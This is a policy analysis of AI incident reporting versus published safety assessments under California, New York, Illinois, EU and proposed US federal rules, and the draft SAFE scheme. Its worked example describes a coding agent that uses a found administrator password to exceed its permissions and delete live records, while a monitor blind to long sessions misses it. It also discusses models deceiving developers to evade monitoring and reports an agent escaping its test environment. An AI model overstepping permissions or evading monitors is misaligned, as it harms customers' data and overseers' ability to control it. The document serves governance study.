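# Aggregated incident reporting versus published AI safety assessments

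## Incident reports, safety assessments and who sees them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write safety assessments around the time of a release. These describe what a model could do, what risks follow and how well its safeguards work. When something goes wrong, developers may also write an incident report, which records that one event. Several laws now require one or both, but there is much less agreement about how much of either the public should see. One position is that a regulator should collect incident reports in confidence and publish only anonymised totals, and that developers can then keep their assessments private.

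A safety assessment uses test results to argue for a conclusion about what might happen. Its author may work for the developer or for an outside evaluator, and the conclusion can be wrong even if every number is right. An incident report describes something that did happen. Its author may be mistaken about the cause, but the event has usually left traces. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that tests before release cover the failures that testers anticipated, under controlled conditions, while use in the world turns up failures that nobody anticipated. However, a developer can also assess a danger that has never materialised, for which there is no incident to report.

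### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The two overlap, as when an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) leaves its test environment without damaging anything. Official definitions differ on how to separate them.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, place events on a path from flaw to harm. A hazard is a flaw in the system, and a situation arises when the flaw is exposed to the outside world. The path then leads to a near miss or a harm event, both of which they call incidents. For example, a chatbot that tends to misstate drug doses has a hazard, and a hospital that lets its doctors consult the chatbot has created a situation. The result is a near miss if a pharmacist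 spots the wrong dose in time, or a harm event if the patient takes it and falls ill.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses "AI incident" in *Name it to tame it* only for events that led to harm. It calls potentially harmful events "AI hazards", a wider use of "hazard" than Wei and Heim's. Sidhu and colleagues read the EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" as also resting mainly on harm that has occurred. California's "critical safety incident" includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

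If AI is like other fields, counting only harmful events as incidents leaves out most of the events people could learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed no one and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The ratio for AI is unknown because no widely adopted system collects near misses yet.

### Three separate choices

Any disclosure rule has to settle what a developer reports, who receives it, and in what detail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates these decisions, which arguments about "transparency" often treat as one. Its list of what a reporting system must specify includes the events, the information about them, and who receives "information about individual events or aggregated statistics".

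A report can cover an assessment, an incident or a near miss, and a country can regulate any of these without the others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares governance arrangements, therefore scores disclosure rules separately from incident and near-miss reporting.

The recipient can be a regulator, independent reviewers, an industry body or the public. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop at the US standards agency, defines incident reporting as a formal, one-way notice to a government authority after the event. It distinguishes this from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a draft scheme in which an industry-led body without enforcement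 powers would collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses in confidence and publish guidance based on them. In all these arrangements, the account leaves the company. Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) excludes a company's own bug tracker and customer complaint file from incident reporting because they stay inside the company.

In confidential reporting, the receiving body knows the source but may not disclose it. In anonymous reporting, it does not know the source, so it has trouble asking further questions. Neither arrangement is the same as protection from penalty. SAFE offers companies no formal safe harbour, meaning legal protection for what they disclose, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Aviation in the United States offers both confidentiality and protection from penalty. Gabriel Accascina,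 a commercial pilot, recalls in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that he strayed into controlled airspace after a garbled radio call and reported himself to NASA, which does not regulate pilots. NASA protected his identity, and his prompt report also earned him limited immunity.

A report can be shared in full, with redactions, as a summary or only as part of a total. De-identification removes anything in a report that would show who made it or whom it concerns. Aggregation combines many reports into totals, rates or patterns that do not name the reporters. A regulator can de-identify a report and still publish what happened, and Accascina's own rule for AI is "reports confidential, lessons public". So a promise to protect the source does not by itself require publishing only totals.

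### An incident on its way to a yearly total

Suppose a frontier developer called Larkfield supplies a coding agent to a freight company. The agent may read the live shipping records but may change only a test copy. During an overnight job, it finds an administrator's password in a log file, uses it and deletes 40,000 live records. Larkfield runs a monitor, a second program that reads the agent's work and raises an alarm when the agent exceeds its permissions. The monitor misses the deletion because it reads only the most recent part of long sessions. Suppose too that the law in this invented country covers every event in which an agent exceeds its permissions, a broader definition than California's or the EU's.

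The first step is detection, and here the customer detects the problem on finding records missing two days later. That is not unusual. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Larkfield's engineers reconstruct the night's events from their logs. Anything the logs did not capture is permanently lost, as is any similar overreach that no customer noticed. Under-reporting, the gap between the incidents that happen and those companies report, therefore begins before anyone has decided to hide anything.

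Larkfield then files an initial report with the date, the system, the damage and a suspected cause. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that reporters mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, and add follow-up and final reports as the investigation goes on. By the final report, Larkfield can explain both the password and the monitor's blind spot, but it leaves out the full session record and the explanations its engineers considered and dropped.

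The regulator's staff sort the report by severity and ask whether the danger persists. Because they know the source, they can phone Larkfield and ask whether other customers use the same monitor. Two others do, and both have lost data in the same way. The regulator counts this as three incidents, though Sidhu and colleagues find no settled answer on whether such a case is one incident or three. The file now holds more information than anyone outside Larkfield has seen before or will see later. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the knowledge gap between AI companies and governments as a main reason to require such reports, and at this stage the gap has narrowed, at least for the regulator.

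De-identification starts with removing the names of the company, the model and the customers, but it must also cover other details that could identify the developer. Few developers sell agents to freight firms, and perhaps only one uses a monitor that skips the start of a long session. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories coarse enough for each to hold a sufficient number of reports, and it accepts the resulting "granularity trade-off". The trade-off is severe for Larkfield because the sentence about the monitor is both the one another developer could act on immediately and the one most likely to identify Larkfield.

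An official next codes the event into categories. Some schemes sort incidents by cause and others by the harm done, and Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Schemes also become outdated, and one built around older techniques would put most of today's incidents under "other". If two offices code incidents differently, their combined counts mean little, so Dixon and Frase want all agencies to use one standard set of fields.

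| Stage | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's final report | Names of company, model and customer; password found in a log file; 40,000 live records deleted; monitor skipped the start of a long session |
| Regulator's file | All of that, two further customers with the same loss, and the date on which Larkfield repaired the monitor |
| After de-identification | A coding agent used a stored password to exceed its permissions and deleted a customer's data; monitoring failed |
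| After coding | Agent; exceeded permissions; loss of data; severity 2 of 5 |
| Annual publication | 17 reports of agents exceeding permissions, 6 of them with loss of data |

The annual publication reports how often incidents happened but not how they happened. It can also include patterns that don't appear in any single report. If the regulator's analysts read all 17 files and find a stored password in five of them, they can publish that pattern without naming anyone, and every developer can check its own logs for passwords. The analysts can find the pattern only if someone recorded the passwords in the spreadsheet or if they go back to the narratives.

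### An assessment on its way to a system card

Five months before the deletion, Larkfield had assessed the model behind the agent. Its testers gave the agent 400 tasks that would have been easier if it exceeded its permissions. It exceeded them in eight tasks, and the monitor caught seven. No test session lasted more than an hour.

The internal assessment is 90 pages long. It contains the tasks, the records of the eight failures, a description of how the monitor works, and a note from two engineers who object that customers will leave the agent running all night. An outside evaluator gets a week with the model and adds a chapter. Larkfield's managers read the assessment, decide the remaining risk is low, and approve the release.

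Security staff then remove details of how the monitor works, since an attacker could use them to get past it, and lawyers remove trade secrets. Somebody condenses what remains into three pages of the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The card includes the eight failures in 400 tasks, the seven alarms and the low-risk verdict, but omits the engineers' objection and perhaps the length of the sessions.

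California's law is an example of a legal minimum. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, large frontier developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer that redacts material must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and must keep the original for five years. These requirements don't plainly oblige a developer to publish how long its test sessions ran. That information would let an outside reader see that Larkfield had tested its monitor on short jobs but sold it for long ones.

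Even a system card with little detail identifies a company and a model and gives an argument that outsiders can challenge. The yearly total covers events outside the laboratory, but it doesn't identify a company or model, or include an argument. To see that the deleted records exposed a weakness in the assessment, someone has to compare it with the incident file. The regulator can do this if it holds both documents, but a member of the public who has the system card and the 17 reports cannot, because nothing links any of the reports to Larkfield.

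### The claim in its strong and weak forms

This section examines the claim that developers need not publish their safety assessments if a regulator collects incident reports in confidence and publishes the totals. In the strong version, Larkfield would release its model with no public assessment, and outsiders would judge the safety of such models by the yearly total of incident reports. In the weak version, Larkfield would still publish assessments but withhold some of the detail, on the ground that the regulator sees information the public does not.

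The strong form changes all three choices. It replaces forecasts with past events, the public with the regulator, and text with totals. Each change needs its own argument. Evidence that people report their mistakes more freely in confidence, for instance, bears on who should receive incident reports, but has little to do with whether Larkfield should publish a system card. The strong form must also account for dangers that have not yet produced an event. If Larkfield had assessed whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody had yet tried, the yearly count for that category would be zero whether or not the safeguards worked.

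The weak form depends less on the totals. It requires a regulator or another competent reviewer who reads the withheld passages, and a reason to think that publishing each passage would do more harm than good. Larkfield could meet that standard for withholding how its monitor works, but would struggle to meet it for withholding the length of its test sessions.

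## What AI laws publish and what they keep with the regulator

The statute determines whether a regulator ever reads what Larkfield withholds. California enacted the first state law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted versions of it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), treats the three laws as one regulatory template. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for safety and accountability.

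The law divides developers into two tiers. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Both tiers must report critical safety incidents, but only large frontier developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

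### What Californian developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk across all its models. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the response to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. It must also follow the framework, and the penalty for not doing so is the same as for failing to report an incident.

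A framework describes methods and need not contain any results. Larkfield's framework might explain how the company tests its monitors without mentioning the eight failures in 400 tasks. Results belong in the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can be a page of basic facts, such as the release date, the languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and it may put all of this in a system card.

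The statute sets no minimum length or level of detail for a summary. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Larkfield cited its 400 tasks as evidence that the model would not evade human control, but left out that every session ended within an hour. The state's attorney general could argue that the omission misled readers. Larkfield could answer that nobody had yet seen the monitor fail on a long job, though the note from its two engineers would weaken that answer if it came to light.

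A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. The statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so a model that only the company's own staff use needs no report, however capable it is.

### What goes to the Office of Emergency Services

For models in internal use, a large developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents. Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs both the summaries and the incident reports to a secure portal, which the public can also use to report incidents.

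A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be the police or another public safety agency, so the 24-hour report need not go to the Office of Emergency Services.

Under the act, a report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't have to explain the cause or identify the safeguard that failed. A developer that later learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to. Larkfield's final report, which described a stolen password and a monitor that skipped the start of long sessions, would go well beyond the legal minimum. The office's staff could ask for more, but the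 act gives them no express power to compel an answer.

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports made under the act's whistleblower rules are all exempt from California's public-records law. The attorney general or the office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. In the act's final section, the legislature justified the secrecy on the grounds that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That section contains no finding to support the separate argument that companies would be more candid in confidence.

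A developer has no duty to send the state the passages it cuts from a published document. Larkfield likewise has no duty to send the long internal document it condensed into its three pages. For a released model, California's regulator therefore starts with the same system card as everyone else. This weakens the argument that redaction is acceptable because the regulator sees the rest.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

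The statute's definition decides which events enter the state's files. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
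4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A test designed to bring out such behaviour does not count.

The second and fourth depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

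Larkfield's deleted shipping records fall outside all four categories. Nobody was hurt, the loss was far below $1 billion, and the agent used a password it had found without deceiving anyone at Larkfield. A developer would also have nothing to report under the first category if a thief copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them. The whistleblower chapter of the same act defines that category slightly more broadly, to include damage to property.

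Only the fourth category clearly covers events that have hurt nobody, and it is difficult to apply. The developer's engineers must decide whether the model deceived them, whether it did so to escape monitoring, and whether the episode shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Two honest companies could disagree about similar logs. The yearly total could be zero even if agents had exceeded their permissions many thousands of times.

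### What the annual report covers

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so the totals exclude any public reports it doesn't review. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

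The statute requires the office to "produce" this report and send it to the legislature and the governor, but does not expressly require anyone to publish it. The public will probably still be able to read it, because California's online register of agency reports has an entry for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, with a place for the title and a link. The entry gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and lists no report filed so far.

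The annual report does not have to cover the internal-use assessments, because the provision mentions only critical safety incidents and no other clause requires totals from the quarterly summaries. A qualifying incident caused by an internal model would count, but the office need not show internal incidents separately. The attorney general must produce a second annual report, also anonymised and aggregated, on complaints from employees who work on these risks. An employee's warning about an internal model could therefore be included in a total even though the company's own assessment of that model could not.

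California already comes close to the strong form of the claim for models that a company uses only internally. The assessment and the incident reports are confidential, and the state publishes incident totals. The public also gets the company's framework, which must describe how the company assesses and manages the risk from internal use but need not include what it found.

### New York and Illinois

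New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amended act as closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's online statute entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists its effective date as 1 January 2027.

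The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains the same four categories of incident, the same transparency report and the same permission to redact. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe so. Each repeat violation can cost a large developer up to $3 million.

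New York's annual report, which begins in 2028, can be broader than California's. Besides the anonymised incident totals, it must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. That wording would let officials describe the internal-use summaries in general terms, though it doesn't require them to. Under the act, the office may also consider regulations that require developers to publish more, such as information after a critical safety incident. New York could therefore require developers to publish accounts of individual incidents without passing another law.

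Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again contains California's four categories. Developers have 72 hours to report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The first annual report is due by 1 January 2029 and, as in New York, must include other information that the agency considers relevant to frontier safety.

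Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit of large developers. An outside auditor with no financial stake in the developer checks whether it has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, assessments and publication. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of the published documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

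If state officials ask for the auditor's report, the developer must give them access, but it may still make the redactions that the Illinois act permits. An independent auditor, whom the developer pays, reads the passages that the public cannot see. This is better than California's arrangement, in which the unredacted text need not leave the company. However, an audit of compliance is narrower than a review of the safety argument. Larkfield could comply with every duty on frameworks and summaries while relying on tests that were too short.

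Because the three definitions match, one event could appear in three annual reports. A developer that operates in all three states would have to notify each of them, and each would add the incident to its own anonymised total. Someone who added up the totals could count one incident three times, and would have difficulty spotting the mistake because the names are removed.

### The European Union

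The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the regulator much more of the assessment. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess and mitigate the risks, and must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the act's requirements.

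A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security must give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. In limited circumstances it can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. The report covers the tests, the risks, the safeguards and the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. Under these rules Larkfield would probably have had to send the AI Office a report much closer to its 90-page assessment than to its three-page summary.

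The public's access is more limited. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not summarise the report on a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. California requires large developers to publish a summary for their releases without this condition, but the full assessment stays in the company, whereas in the EU the regulator receives the full report.

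A serious incident under the AI Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets a different deadline for each kind of event, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

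- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which somebody steals the model's weights or the model copies them out itself;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules.

These deadlines are for the first report. Under the Code, the developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, as far as it knows them. California's short and plain statement does not have to include either. The Code's five-day category also covers the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured.

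Article 78 of the act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain, including trade secrets, confidential. Neither the act nor the Code requires the AI Office to publish yearly incident totals for these models. The EU therefore gives its regulator the most complete information of any of these regimes but guarantees the public less than the three American states do.

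### The federal bills

Congress has passed no equivalent law. The broadest of the 2026 proposals is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Its original text would remove the injury requirement from two of the state categories, so any unauthorised access to a model's weights or any loss of control would be a critical safety incident. That could cover events such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in that attack. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum commentary on the bill, three of the four reporting triggers require no harm, and the reporting deadline is 72 hours.

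The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish their frameworks and undergo a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), says they would also publish the audit report with redactions and send it to federal officials. A higher tier would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Licensed independent organisations would assess how well these companies limit catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department would set up a secure way to receive their reports. Federal officials would then have an outside judgement of each company's safeguards, which none of the three state laws provides.

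The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the bill's framework would also take precedence over new state laws on auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Even without that provision, a federal reporting rule could reduce California's totals. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, which need not require a report to California. If developers used this option, the state's annual report could omit incidents that still occurred. New York allows a similar substitution but requires developers to send its office copies of the federal reports.

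LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, lists the House Energy and Commerce Committee as the lead committee. Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Politico had reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

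Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. It would require developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky to report incidents to the department within seven days. The bill covers attempts by a model to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems or privileges. Larkfield's agent gained unauthorised access when it used the administrator's password, so the loss of the freight company's records would be reportable if the department had designated Larkfield's model as risky.

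Despite its title, Moran's bill also covers some of the content of a safety assessment. A developer would have to report that a model could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon, even if nobody had tried. The developer would also have to report near misses in which only luck or an outsider's action prevented serious harm. This near-miss clause would not apply if the developer's own safeguard had prevented the harm.

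The reports would contain more than California requires, including any known cause or safeguard failure. Supplementary reports would be mandatory when material new facts emerged. The Commerce Department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of any supplementary report. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* quotes Moran as saying the government would have "the information needed to act quickly".

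The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, would keep incident reports from the public by exempting them from federal, state and local disclosure laws (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Nobody could use the reports as evidence against the developer in court, and governments could not use them to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still use them to respond to a danger, and a plaintiff could still sue over the underlying event using other evidence. The bill does not require a published assessment or an annual total. In their July roundup, Lau and colleagues mention a third approach, a Senate bill by Mark Warner that would combine testing before deployment with voluntary incident reporting.

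### Totals alongside assessments

All three state laws require both published summaries of assessments and annual totals of incidents. The summaries and totals cover different information, and the state's totals do not excuse a developer from publishing the summary for a released model. The laws are therefore not precedents for applying the strong form to released models, though their rules for internal models come close.

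Unlike the other proposals, Moran's bill would keep reports confidential without requiring the publication of either assessments or totals. It would not repeal the state laws, so a developer could still have to publish its system card in California while reporting confidentially to the federal government. If Congress passed the bill and also overrode the state laws, the public would have no guaranteed access to assessments or totals. The table compares the enacted laws with Moran's bill and leaves out the FRONTIER Act because its text is changing.

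| Law | What the public sees | What only the regulator sees | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; transparency report with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use assessments | Annual report on reviewed incidents from 1 January 2027; separate annual report on employee complaints |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus a list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use assessments | Annual report on reviewed incidents from 1 January 2028, with other relevant safety information |
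| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus a summary of the yearly audit and the redacted audit report | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use assessments | Annual report on reviewed incidents by 1 January 2029, with other relevant safety information |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Full model reports; serious-incident reports, with updates and root causes | No required annual total |
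| Moran's bill (proposed) | Nothing required | Reports of incidents, some near misses and dangerous capabilities; the department must tell congressional leaders about urgent and supplementary reports | None required |

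## The case for confidential reports and published totals

No enacted law reflects the strong form of the claim for released models. The argument for it is that people who write safety assessments know that customers, rivals, attackers and opposing lawyers will read whatever the company publishes, so they leave out the parts that could do damage. A regulator that received reports in confidence would learn more than the public does now. It could then publish totals, using categories defined the same way for every company. On this view, the public would lose little if system cards disappeared.

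Seven arguments support parts of this position, but the people who make them mostly want a weaker version of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes several of the arguments but supports only the weaker version. It would keep specific vulnerabilities and some commercial information from the public, but it often gives priority to public disclosure. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, makes the fullest case for incident reporting, but as a complement to tests before release.

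None of these supporters openly argues that totals should replace published assessments, and neither do the critics of California's SB 53 cited in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti reports that OpenAI warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law he blames for long court battles over building. He also quotes an analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who objected that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". The analyst's remark suggests a preference for judging companies by outcomes, but neither objection proposes confidential reports or published totals.

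### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) shows how confidential reporting might work. People at Nvidia, Hugging Face, Cisco and several other companies in an industry coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, drafted it, and the Linux Foundation published it for comment on 4 August 2026. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which Accascina reported his airspace error. Boitano compared an agent's harness, the software through which the agent receives information and acts, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

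Members would have to report when an AI system enters another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also report certain near misses. A company that believed its agent was working in a simulation would still have to report. If Larkfield joined SAFE, it would probably have to report the deleted shipping records, although California's law does not require it to.

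Under the draft, members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure. Members would also send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary report within 30 days and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. They could hold back the public report for security, legal or investigative reasons. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and could publish tests, detection rules and secure configurations for others to use.

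SAFE would therefore publish much more than totals. In its announcement, the Linux Foundation also does not propose that members stop publishing safety assessments, so SAFE offers little support for the strong form of the case. Its sponsors have taken a position on incident reports but not on system cards.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part of the scheme. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that break-ins make headlines, but nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. Other companies running similar agents could use that information. He thinks existing channels for reporting software flaws are poorly suited to such cases, because an agent's behaviour may leave no specific flaw to repair.

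Much depends on who joins. Another Nvidia vice president, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nvidia started the alliance, which had moved to the Linux Foundation by 2 September (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*). The alliance's website lists SAFE as a current request for comments (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*).

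Accascina supports the idea but argues in CircleID that the draft has no counterpart to NASA, a public body with no commercial stake in the result. SAFE would depend on participating organisations and admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". He would let the reporting company correct errors and point out concrete dangers, but not decide alone whether publication is safe.

### Candour and liability

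The argument from candour, on which ASRS rests, has three premises:

1. The people who know most about a failure often risk punishment or embarrassment by admitting it.
2. They report more failures, and in more detail, when nobody can use the report against them.
3. A regulator can prevent more harm with full reports than with thin ones.

The conclusion is that a regulator should protect its sources and publish only what does not expose them.

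Gailmard and colleagues write that AI companies that admit a failure risk legal liability, closer scrutiny by regulators, damage to their reputation and losing ground to competitors. They suggest that a reporting body could also give companies something in return, such as technical support or access to data from the whole industry. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes some outside researchers who find flaws in AI models and don't report them, partly because they lack legal protection. But these researchers have reason to fear the developers themselves, whose terms of service often prohibit safety research, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Keeping their findings from the public would not remove that threat.

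The second premise may also be true of pilots but not of companies. Commenting on Accascina's article in CircleID, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get for reporting. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not its pilot reports it, while an AI oversight body would depend on what companies volunteered. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

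All three premises, even if true, concern incident reports, so supporters who want to extend the argument to safety assessments would have to show that publication makes assessors less frank. It plausibly does for parts of an assessment. The two Larkfield engineers who objected to all-night use might never have written their note if they had expected customers to read it. But Larkfield could protect them by keeping the 90-page document confidential and publishing the three-page summary. The need for candour would justify abolishing the summary only if its existence distorted the longer document, for example because managers stopped people from recording doubts that the managers would then have to summarise.

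ASRS publishes individual de-identified reports, which any pilot can read, as well as totals. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems, most of them American government schemes for medicine, transport and cybersecurity, and found that all of them give the public some access to their data.

Fear of liability can also make published assessments less informative. Suppose Larkfield's system card stated that no test session lasted more than an hour. The freight company could quote that sentence in court as evidence that Larkfield had sold a monitor for overnight jobs without testing it on one. Expecting this, Larkfield's lawyers would advise cutting the sentence. If every developer's lawyers do the same, published assessments become too vague to be useful, and at least one reader would learn more from a confidential report.

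Gailmard and colleagues note that when listed companies disclose AI risks to investors in American securities filings, the disclosures tend to be general and short on technical detail. Legal caution is a likely reason, though a company may also have little technical detail to give, or may want to keep it from rivals.

Confidentiality alone solves only part of the problem, because a court can often order a company to hand over unpublished documents. Under SAFE, members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and the credentials it used. A plaintiff would want all of these, and members would have no legal safe harbour. Four of the 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared shield some reporters from civil liability. For the two systems run by the Food and Drug Administration, the drug and device regulator, they list a shield only for healthcare providers who report voluntarily.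 They list none for the manufacturers who must report, and a frontier developer is more like a manufacturer than a healthcare provider.

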